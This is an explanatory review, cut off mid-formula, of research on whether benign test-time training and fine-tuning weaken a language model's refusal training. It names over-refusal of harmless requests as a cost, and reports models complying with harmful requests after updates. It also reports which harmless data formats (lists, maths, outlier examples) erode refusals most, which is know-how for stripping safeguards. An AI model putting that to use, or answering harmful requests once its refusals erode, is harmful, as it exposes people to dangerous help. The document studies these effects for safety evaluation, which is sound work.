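# Do harmless test-time weight updates weaken a language model's safety training?

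## How a model is updated at test time, and what safety training put in its weights

Test-time training changes a language model's weights shortly before it answers a query, by training it a little further on text related to that query. A language model is a large neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those predictions. Developers normally freeze the weights after training, so every user gets replies from the same model.

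Researchers update a model's weights at test time because it can raise accuracy on hard problems, sometimes by a lot. But the same weights also hold the model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. Developers train the model to do this before release and usually test it with the weights frozen. The tendency may not survive a few more training steps, even if they are done in good faith on a grid puzzle or a maths question.

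### The update, step by step

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, write the update as a single operation:

$$\theta' = \mathcal{T}(\theta, D; \lambda)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights before the update, $\theta'$ for the weights after it, $D$ for the adaptation data (the text the model trains on) and $\lambda$ for the training settings. These include the number of steps and the learning rate, which scales how far the weights move in each step.

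Inside $\mathcal{T}$ sits ordinary gradient descent. A loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts $D$, and each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss fastest:

$$\theta_s = \theta_{s-1} - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_{s-1}; D), \qquad s = 1, \dots, S$$

The process starts at $\theta_0 = \theta$, uses learning rate $\alpha$, and ends after $S$ steps with $\theta' = \theta_S$. The usual loss for a text $z$ is the next-token loss, $-\log p_\theta(z)$, which is small when the model gave high probability to each token that came next. Mathematically, this is fine-tuning, the further training that developers routinely give a finished model. Here, though, $D$ is usually small and specific to the query, and the user is waiting for an answer.

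*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applies test-time training to ARC, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids in which one hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. If a puzzle has four pairs, the program makes four practice puzzles with known answers by hiding the second grid of each pair in turn and presenting the other three pairs as examples. It makes many more by reordering the examples, flipping or rotating the grids and swapping colours, because the pairs still share one rule after these changes. The practice puzzles, capped at 250 for each original puzzle, form the training set $D$. The model takes a small number of gradient steps on $D$ and answers the original puzzle with the updated weights $\theta'$.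 The program then restores $\theta$ before the next puzzle.

This raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model about sixfold on a sample of 80 puzzles, and an eight-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the public validation set. Akyürek and colleagues had already fine-tuned both models on synthetic puzzles, so the gain came on top of conventional training. Removing the flips, rotations and colour swaps from $D$ reduced the number of solved puzzles by 55%.

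### Other sources of training text

Most queries come without worked examples, and the simplest option then is to train on the prompt itself. Before replying, the model takes training steps that make the words of the user's question more predictable, with no answer in the data. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* describes one such method, TLM, which lowers the model's perplexity on unlabelled test inputs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so a lower value means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. The premise is that a model which predicts the question better will also answer it better. This might help with a question full of hospital jargon, for example.

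A program can also retrieve text that resembles the query. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, retrieved the closest matches to each test passage from a huge database and fine-tuned the model on them before applying it to that passage. According to *Reproducibility Report* (2025), a separate network turns the passage into a vector, an index finds the stored texts with the nearest vectors, and the model trains on those texts with one gradient update. The original experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, early models that had no refusal training and so no safety behavior for the updates to weaken. The experiments do show that a test-time update can involve very little training.

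Finally, the model can generate its own training text. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most frequent final answer is treated as correct. Each reply earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise, and gradient steps then make the rewarded replies more probable. The process uses no human labels, and the reward measures agreement with the majority rather than correctness. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 replies per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, the score of one seven-billion-parameter model rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

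The vote is unnecessary when a computer can score an answer directly. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter open model on one research problem at a time, for 50 steps with 512 attempts per step. They rewarded each attempt by its measured quality, such as the speed of a GPU program. For one competition task, the model's best program ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) uses no reward. The model takes gradient steps on its own reasoning attempts under the next-token loss, and the updated model writes the final answer. In all these variants, $D$ depends on the model. In the reinforcement-learning variants, $D$ also changes during the update, because each step changes the weights that generate the next batch of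 attempts.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The operator must also choose which weights the update can change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. This takes a lot of memory, because the training program has to store a gradient for each weight and usually some running averages as well. An operator who wants to be able to undo the update must also keep a copy of the original $\theta$.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of large matrices. For one such matrix $W$, LoRA computes with

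$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and only these two change. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32 (the width of $B$ and the height of $A$), the two added matrices together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used rank 32. Antonelli and colleagues tried both kinds of training on their smaller models but only LoRA on the two largest, because full fine-tuning would have needed too much memory.

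Although LoRA keeps $W$ frozen, the model computes with $W + BA$ while the update is in place, so its behavior can change on any input, including inputs that look nothing like $D$. Deleting $BA$ restores the original model exactly.

### Discarding the change or keeping it

Akyürek and colleagues reset the model after every puzzle, and Antonelli and colleagues describe a reset after each answer as standard practice. A reset confines any damage to a single reply. If the operator keeps the update, the damage can affect replies to later queries, including unrelated queries and those from other people.

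A method's name doesn't always show whether an update is used for one question or for many. TTRL sounds like a per-question procedure, but Zuo and colleagues trained the model on a whole benchmark of unlabelled questions before evaluating it on them, using the same updated weights for every question. In *Agentic-TTT* (2026), a trained policy decides for each query whether to update the model, which method to use, and whether an earlier adaptation is sufficient.

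Keeping test-time updates can degrade a model even when nobody feeds it bad data. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) let models train on their own output across streams of 128,000 tokens. Models that kept those updates got worse at predicting unrelated human-written text. When a frozen model wrote the training text instead, more than 98% of the damage disappeared in the two smaller of three configurations. The damage therefore came mainly from the feedback loop, in which each update changes the model that writes the next training example. The study did not measure refusals.

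### Use in 2026

Researchers are actively using test-time training, but it is hardly available as a product so far. Antonelli and colleagues noted in May 2026 that no provider offered a dedicated interface for it, so researchers used fine-tuning services instead. That still appears to be the case in early December 2026. They tested Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines that lets customers train a LoRA addition and set the learning rate, rank and number of steps. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran their experiments on Tinker, at around $500 per problem.

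Some companies update deployed models often, though less often than once per query. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, reports in *Real-time RL for Composer* that it turns user interactions into a new version of its model every five hours. Baseten's *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era* describes a pipeline, built with the startup Trajectory, that merges a finished LoRA addition into the base model and puts the result online in roughly an hour, with separate models for separate customers. Both systems are better thought of as very frequent fine-tuning with kept updates, since neither trains on a query before answering it.

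Slower replies explain part of the gap. According to MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, a query that normally takes less than a minute might take five or ten with the method of Akyürek and colleagues. Serving software is another obstacle, since Baseten points out that the main techniques for making replies fast and cheap, such as reusing earlier computations, depend on the weights staying fixed. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* also cites trust as a problem, and predicts that saved memories and revised instructions will spread sooner than weight updates because they are easier to inspect and reverse.

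Another line of research builds the update into the model's design. TechTalks' *How test-time training allows models to ‘learn’ long documents* (2026) explains that in TTT-E2E, some layers in the last quarter of the network change while the model reads, and a static layer beside each one preserves what the model learned earlier. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) also update only some of the weights in *In-Place Test-Time Training*. According to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), both methods train the whole model to use its updates, over tens of billions of tokens. Findings about chat models that are updated only after training may not apply to these models, which were trained to use their updates.

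### What safety training put in the weights

After its first round of training, on large amounts of text, a model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. It continues text in a plausible way, so it may well follow a request for dangerous instructions with the instructions. Developers change this with further training. They typically start by training the model to predict the replies in example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal.

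Developers then train the model on comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two replies is better, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the language model learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. In Constitutional AI, an AI that follows written principles does much of the judging. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate scoring model and trains the language model on the pairs of better and worse replies. All of these methods change the weights through gradient steps, so Antonelli and colleagues describe current safety alignment as built into the weights.

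The result is a pattern of probabilities. After a harmful request $x$, the aligned model (the model as safety training left it) gives high probability to openings such as "I can't help with that", and then to words that carry the refusal on. The probability of a whole reply $y$ is a product over its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The model's own refusals depend on the same $\theta$ that $\mathcal{T}$ turns into $\theta'$, because the network contains no separate list of forbidden subjects. A company may also filter incoming requests and outgoing replies, and a weight update doesn't change those filters.

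The losses described above are computed on grid puzzles, question text, retrieved passages or attempts at a maths problem. None has a term for refusals, so if an update happens to make refusals less likely, the loss does not correct for it. This is true even of the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which penalises drift from the original model. Their penalty compares the probabilities that the old and new weights give to attempts at the current problem, so a change in how the model answers a harmful request does not increase the penalty.

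## What counts as a harmless update and what counts as lost safety

People can call an update harmless because the training text contains nothing dangerous, because the person running it means well, or because the loss does not favour harmful replies. Usually all three are true, but researchers have built cases in which only some of them are.

Training text can be harmless even when the person who wrote it intends harm. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on three kinds of data: harmful requests with harmful answers, ten handwritten examples that contain nothing toxic but teach the model to put obedience first, and ordinary instruction collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. A content filter would catch the harmful answers but might well miss the obedience examples, even though they were written to weaken the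 model. Only the instruction collections are harmless in both text and intent.

Whether an update weakens safety can depend on what behavior it trains, even when the text is harmless and the intent is good. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse. A safety classifier flagged none of the examples, yet the models became much more likely to answer harmful requests. This happened only under certain conditions, and training on ordinary harmless instructions had little effect in the same experiments. The classifier also flagged 0.6% of a cleaned copy of Alpaca, so data that researchers call benign may not be entirely harmless.

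Whether an objective is harmless can depend on the text the model trains on. Test-time reinforcement learning rewards the reply that wins a majority vote. On a maths problem that reply is an answer, but on a harmful request it could be a refusal or harmful instructions. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that mixing harmful requests into the training stream often made models refuse more, because most of their replies to those requests were already refusals.

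In the strict sense, an update is harmless (or benign) if its training text contains no harmful request or answer and its author intends no harm. The training objective needs a separate check.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an operator trains the model on every prompt before answering it, and a user asks how to break into a company's network. The operator means no harm, but the training text is a harmful request, so the update is not harmless in the strict sense. Antonelli and colleagues ran this experiment and describe it as training without any harmful data, meaning they added no harmful answers or examples. Their result is good evidence about a well-meant procedure that treats all prompts alike, but weaker evidence about how training on harmless text affects refusals.

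If the operator trains the model only on the prompt and restores the weights after each reply, the model always answers a harmful request with weights that have just been trained on that request. A strictly harmless update can affect the reply to a harmful request only if the training text comes from elsewhere, such as retrieved passages or worked examples, or if the operator keeps the update for later prompts.

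The cleanest test of the question is to train a model on a maths problem and then give it a harmful request, because the training text, intent and objective are all harmless. Khattar and colleagues trained five models, none larger than eight billion parameters, with 250 steps of test-time reinforcement learning on competition maths. They then gave each model three sets of harmful requests worded to get past refusals. Across the 15 comparisons, the share of harmful replies never rose by more than two percentage points, and in one it fell by 30.

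Harmless requests that the aligned model wrongly refuses are harder to classify. For example, the model may refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process because of the word "kill". A developer might try to fix this with an update that includes the question and a helpful answer. The update is harmless in the strict sense, but it directly trains the model against refusing, which is the situation that Wang and colleagues studied, so it could still weaken safety. Training on the prompt alone avoids this particular problem because the training text contains no answer.

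### Counting harmful replies

Safety erosion is a rise in real compliance with harmful requests that a weight update causes. To measure it, researchers give the same harmful requests to the aligned model and the updated model, and a judge (usually another language model) labels each reply. Let $h_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge rates reply $j$ to request $i$ as harmful compliance and 0 otherwise. With $n$ requests and $k$ replies to each,

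$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_{ij}, \qquad \text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j} h_{ij}.$$

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of replies that are harmful. The term comes from security research, but researchers use it even when there is no attack. ASR@10 is the share of requests for which at least one of ten replies is harmful. Antonelli and colleagues emphasise ASR@10 because they count even one harmful reply as a failure. It also accounts for the fact that a persistent user can ask again.

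ASR@10 can look alarming when ASR is tiny. If each reply to a request has a 2% chance of being harmful and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{10} \approx 0.18.$$

An ASR of 2% can go with an ASR@10 of about 18% if the model is equally likely to comply with every request, or with an ASR@10 of 2% if it always complies with one request in 50 and never with the others. Comparing the two figures shows how widely harmful replies are spread across requests. After two steps of prompt-only LoRA training, Llama3 8B had an ASR of 7.4% and an ASR@10 of 22%. If the harmful replies had been spread evenly, ASR@10 would have been about 54%, so they came mostly from a small group of requests.

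The main test set of Antonelli and colleagues has 50 requests, so each request is worth two percentage points of ASR@10. A rise from 2% to 4% means one more request produced a harmful reply. A score of 22%, or 11 requests out of 50, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 35% if the requests are a random sample of harmful requests. Small differences between models or step counts on this set are therefore very weak evidence of a real difference in safety.

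The definition also requires that the update itself causes the rise. This is easy to test when the model trains only on the prompt, because it gets the same prompt with and without the update. When the training data include extra examples, the experimenter should also test the model with those examples in the prompt but without training on them. Antonelli and colleagues ran this control for their adversarial tests and found that the examples did far less damage when the model wasn't trained on them.

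### Broken replies

Repeated training on one short text can break a model's output. The model may repeat a phrase for hundreds of words, produce gibberish, or introduce an answer and then stop. Such output doesn't help anyone do harm, but a judge may still count it as compliance, especially if it opens with "Sure, here is".

Antonelli and colleagues tested their judge, Llama3 70B, on 300 human-labelled replies from the JailbreakBench benchmark. It matched the human labels on 91% of them. They then added 50 broken replies from their own test-time training runs. The judge rated all 50 as unsafe, and its accuracy fell to 78%. A set of simple rules for spotting repetition and similar faults caught 45 of the 50. A second language model, which judged only whether a reply was a real answer, caught all 50 and brought accuracy to 92.3%.

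The judge made the same 27 mistakes on the 300 human-labelled replies with and without the validity check, so it did not get better at its original task. Its accuracy ended above 91% only because it now classified all 50 extra replies correctly. An earlier version of the validity judge mistook replies that the benchmark had cut short for broken ones, which raised the number of missed harmful replies from 6 to 26. The 50 extra replies do not show how often prompt-only training breaks a reply, because broken replies often began with an opening that the model had learned from adversarial training data.

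In all their reported ASR figures, Antonelli and colleagues count a reply only if it is both valid and unsafe. This is the right rule for measuring harm, but it means that an update that ruins the model will also lower its ASR. A fall after many steps could therefore mean that refusals have recovered or that the model no longer writes coherent answers.

Studies that count refusals instead of harmful replies have a related problem, because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuned model that answered a request for political insults with a bland sentence about the economy, which the benchmark's evaluator counted as fulfilling the request. Searching for stock refusal phrases is an even cruder method. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour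 in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with a judge's 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, phrase matching underestimated the rate, at 7.0% compared with the judge's 11.5%.

### Over-compliance and fewer wrongful refusals

An update might make a model more willing to answer all requests. The model will then comply with more harmful requests, which is erosion by the definition above, but it will also refuse fewer harmless ones, which is an improvement. It may still tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. A study that tests only harmful requests cannot distinguish greater overall willingness from a loss of that ability, and a study that counts all refusals together may report the drop in refusals of harmless requests as damage.

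Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests, and a higher $c$ means less willingness to refuse anything.

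A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of 2.58 and a $c$ of −0.76. If an update lowers those rates to 90% and 9%, the model fails to refuse five times as many harmful requests, but $d'$ is almost the same as before, at 2.62, while $c$ rises to 0.03. If the refusal rate on harmless requests stayed at 30% instead, $d'$ would fall to 1.81.

There is some evidence that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activations of Llama3 8B before and after harmless fine-tuning. The activations for harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate, but a signal associated with compliance grew. Khattar and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their finding that adding 50 ordinary instructions to the maths problems did raise harmful compliance.

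Antonelli and colleagues tested for refusals on 100 harmless requests on the same topics as JailbreakBench's harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of replies that were refusals after prompt-only LoRA training. Learning rates and other settings also differ between the columns.

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22.0 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
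| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.4 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1 | 12.7 | 9.4 | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama3 8B | 30.0 | 33.0 | 10.2 | 16.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.1 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama3 70B | 11.6 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 8.8 |

Antonelli and colleagues read their refusal rates as a consistent fall across models, and conclude that test-time training erodes the safety boundary "rather than merely shifting it". The prompt-only figures don't fit that reading well. Llama3 8B's refusal rate fell from 30.0% to 10.2% at two steps, but a shift would also lower refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Qwen2.5 7B is better evidence for their conclusion. After one step, its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.4% to 6.8%, and its ASR on the matching harmful requests rose from 2.0% to 22.3%. Greater willingness to answer can't explain both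 increases, though the refusal judge may have mistaken some broken replies for refusals.

The choice of harmless requests matters too. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that recent models wrongly refuse only 0.4% to 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older benchmark, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject. An update would therefore have hardly any wrongful refusals to remove on XSTest.

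Testing a model on harmless requests also guards against the opposite mistake, counting a model as safe because it refuses everything. Wang and colleagues trained one model on a fixed refusal. It then refused all 520 harmful test requests, a perfect safety score, but also refused all 200 ordinary ones.

### Unstable scores

Safety scores can change without any change in the training data. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Dolly and Alpaca, repeating each run with five random seeds, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. After four passes through Dolly, one model could fulfill 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Repeated tests of a single model also varied, generally more after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase was much less reliable.

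Replies can also vary when a model hasn't been updated. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the judge's label changed with the settings. Some of that variation came from the judge rather than the model. Two judges agreed on 89.1% of replies, which is only moderate agreement given how many replies were plain refusals.

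Antonelli and colleagues reduce some of this noise by drawing ten replies per request. In their prompt-only tests, each request also gets its own update, so an unlucky training run affects only one request instead of the whole score. The choice of judge and sampling settings can still shift all the results together.

### The argument to test

The case that test-time training weakens safety without anyone intending it can be put in four steps:

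1. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.
2. A test-time update is a form of fine-tuning.
3. The small size of the update, its self-made data, its low rank and the reset afterwards do not remove the effect.
4. So test-time updates can weaken refusals.

The word "can" is necessary in the first step because Wang and colleagues found little damage from ordinary instructions. Qi and colleagues did find damage from such data, as did Fraser and colleagues. The premise would fail if the damage disappeared when researchers removed every harmful example, repeated the training with several seeds and discounted broken replies. It would also be much weaker if the damage no longer occurred in current models.

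The second step is hard to dispute mathematically for methods that update an ordinary chat model, but it might not predict how the model behaves. Most fine-tuning studies train on questions with answers, whereas prompt-only training uses no answers. If learning to answer is what weakens refusals, the fine-tuning studies provide little evidence about prompt-only updates.

The third step combines four claims, and each could fail separately. Small size would be a real protection if a few update steps at normal learning rates left ASR unchanged on a large set of requests. There is already some evidence against the claim about self-made data. Fraser and colleagues found much less damage when a model trained on its own answers, and the maths result of Khattar and colleagues suggests the same. To show that low rank protects refusals, an experiment would have to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning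 at the same gain on the intended task, because an update that teaches the model less may also damage it less. Resetting the weights after a reply is too late to protect that reply.

Researchers can test the conclusion directly without settling the premises. The most convincing refutation would be an experiment in which they update a model on strictly harmless text, send it many harmful requests before resetting its weights, and find no increase in valid harmful replies beyond the variation between repeated runs. The result would need to hold for several methods and models, at settings where the updates improve the model's answers.

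## How harmless fine-tuning data weakens refusals

The first step of the argument, that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, comes from Qi and colleagues. In the part of their study that used harmless data, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets that pair everyday requests with helpful answers. They trained each model for one epoch (one pass through the data), using Meta's recommended settings for Llama 2. Before and after training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that scored 5.

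| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The starting rates differ slightly because Alpaca and Dolly come with different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Each comparison uses the same system prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the increases. The increases are large, but the models still refused most requests, whereas training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the rates to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama 2. Harmless data weakened refusals more on some subjects than others, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

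Alpaca contains a few questionable examples, but refusals also weakened after harmful entries were filtered out. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used keywords to remove such entries from Alpaca and Dolly before training Llama-2-7B-Chat. They repeated each run with five random seeds and had the judge give lower scores to repetitive or vague replies. On 520 harmful requests, the ASR still rose from 0% to 34.6% with Alpaca and to 44.8% with Dolly. A keyword filter will miss some harmful text, and this one also removed examples of refusals, which might have protected the model. Still, increases this large are hard to attribute to a few bad examples, an unlucky seed or broken replies.

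### Which harmless examples do the damage

Some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others. When He and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 random Alpaca examples, its attack success rate (ASR) was 13.0%. With 100 Alpaca examples they had selected as risky, the ASR was 71.0%, higher than the 65.8% from 100 openly harmful examples. With the 100 Alpaca examples they ranked least risky, it was only 3.8%. For Dolly, the ASR was 8.2% with random examples and 53.3% with risky ones.

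Many of the risky examples were lists or maths questions. To test whether these formats mattered, He and colleagues fine-tuned on new samples of 100 Alpaca examples, and got an ASR of 39.4% with lists and 56.3% with maths. They also took 100 random examples and rewrote the answers as lists while keeping the questions the same, which raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%. The format of an answer can therefore matter a great deal even when its subject is harmless. This may be because lists teach the model to open its reply with "1.", where a refusal would open with an apology.

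The maths result matters because researchers often use test-time training on maths problems. Training on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions, gave Llama 2 an average ASR of 41.0%, though the five runs varied widely. Its accuracy on such problems rose only from 18.4% to 21.0%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K, although harmful data did more damage. But Khattar and colleagues saw almost no increase in harmful replies after test-time reinforcement learning on competition maths, so the subject itself is probably not the problem. The GSM8K models learned to reproduce solutions that someone else had written, while Khattar and colleagues' models learned from their own attempts.

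Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, studied outliers, which are examples that change the weights unusually strongly. They used the same 330 requests and five-point scale as Qi and colleagues. Llama-2-7B-Chat's average harmfulness score was 1.18 before training. Training on 100 outliers raised it to 3.47 with Alpaca and 3.71 with Dolly, while training on 100 random examples left it at 1.13 and 1.21. Much of the increase from outliers remained after further training on 2,000 ordinary examples, which is a concern for any operator who keeps test-time updates.

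Training on answers of fewer than four tokens also made the model refuse much less often, but its replies shrank to a word or two. Such replies can count as harmful without being much help to anyone who wants to do harm.

Both studies focus on the extremes. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored every example for risk, then trained separate models on groups of 1,000 examples from five levels of the ranking. The table shows the ASR for Dolly in percent.

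| Model | Highest risk | High | Middle | Low | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80 | 57 | 37 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

An ordinary instruction dataset, then, contains some examples that remove most of a model's refusals and many that hardly affect them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also found in their DataShield experiments that training on the 1,000 least risky examples left models at least as safe as before.

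An example's risk may not be fixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested the rankings from the two earlier studies, which mostly failed to put the groups in the right order. On Qwen3-8B with Dolly, the top group in one of He and colleagues' rankings had an ASR of 3%, while the middle group had 39%. These results suggest that a list of dangerous formats drawn up for one model may be a poor guide to another. They don't overturn the original result, which concerned the top 100 examples and a different model.

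A simpler ranking, based on an existing model that rates the safety of text, separated the Dolly groups almost as sharply on Qwen3-8B, with an ASR of 60% at the risky end and 5% at the safe end. Some of the riskiest "harmless" examples may therefore contain mildly unsafe text and not be strictly harmless.

### Harmless requests that the model first refused

In an October 2026 study, Wang, Hu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for some of the damage: the model learns to answer requests it used to refuse, and this carries over to harmful ones. They built four training sets for Llama-3.1-8B from the same 100 harmless answers, varying only the wording of the requests. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After 250 training steps, its average harmfulness scores on a five-point scale were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively.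 With the original wording, the score was 1.00, the lowest possible. They ran each set only once, so the small gap between the middle two scores means little, but harmfulness clearly rose with the initial refusal rate.

A high rate of initial refusals was not enough by itself to weaken refusals. The model at first refused 91% and 94% of the harmless requests in two further training sets. It answered 69% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase after training on one set, and 5% after training on the other. In the set that did little damage, the words that triggered the refusals always appeared in the same place. Wang, Hu and colleagues think the model learned to ignore words in that position, so it could fit the training answers without becoming less likely to refuse in general.

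This explanation doesn't account for the results of He and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of their risky Alpaca examples before training, so it had few refusals to unlearn. Training on those examples still raised its harmfulness score to 1.59, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. Harmless text seems to weaken refusals through at least two mechanisms, only one of which depends on the model having refused the training requests. That mechanism should matter little when a model trains on grid puzzles or maths problems, because aligned models rarely refuse those.

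### Experiments that found little damage

Ordinary harmless data sometimes has almost no effect on refusals. After Wang, Hu and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, the average harmfulness scores on 520 requests were 1.04 for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.13 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.00 for Qwen3-4B. Results for specialised models are mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

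The most relevant null result comes from reinforcement learning. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied models that learn from their own answers to maths and coding problems, with a program checking each answer. The share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after this training, across several Qwen2.5 models and five sets of harmful requests. The share rose by 24.8 points in two models that other groups had trained on written solutions.

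The average makes reinforcement learning look a little safer than it was, because some of the starting models refused few requests to begin with. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful replies to 62.6% of the largest set of requests before any further training, and its improvement lowers the average. The fairest comparison starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an aligned model. On the same 1,000 requests, its rate of harmful replies rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement learning on maths, while the two models trained on written solutions reached 27.5% and 50.3%. On the four smaller sets, reinforcement learning made little difference. It probably did some damage, but much less than training on written solutions.

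Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little damage. Let $r$ be a path that a reply to prompt $x$ can take, $g_x(r)$ the chance that this path leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities lie from the old ones. The best possible model under this objective reweights the original probabilities:

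$$p^*(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g_x(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths that tend to be correct become more likely. If correct paths are neither safer nor less safe than incorrect ones, the reweighting leaves the share of safe replies unchanged.

This argument is incomplete because it treats each prompt separately, as if training reached the best distribution for every possible $x$. In practice the model trains only on maths or coding prompts, and the same weights also produce its replies to harmful requests. The theorem can't rule out that a change learned on maths also affects refusals, so the case for reinforcement learning rests mainly on the measurements.

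Safety training can also survive later training that has nothing to do with maths. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected to find the usual loss of safety in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. He trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to act safely, and then trained them to be helpful, using DPO and LoRA both times. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark that simulates the tools and scores safety and helpfulness separately. To measure how much of the safety gain remained, he calculated

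$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

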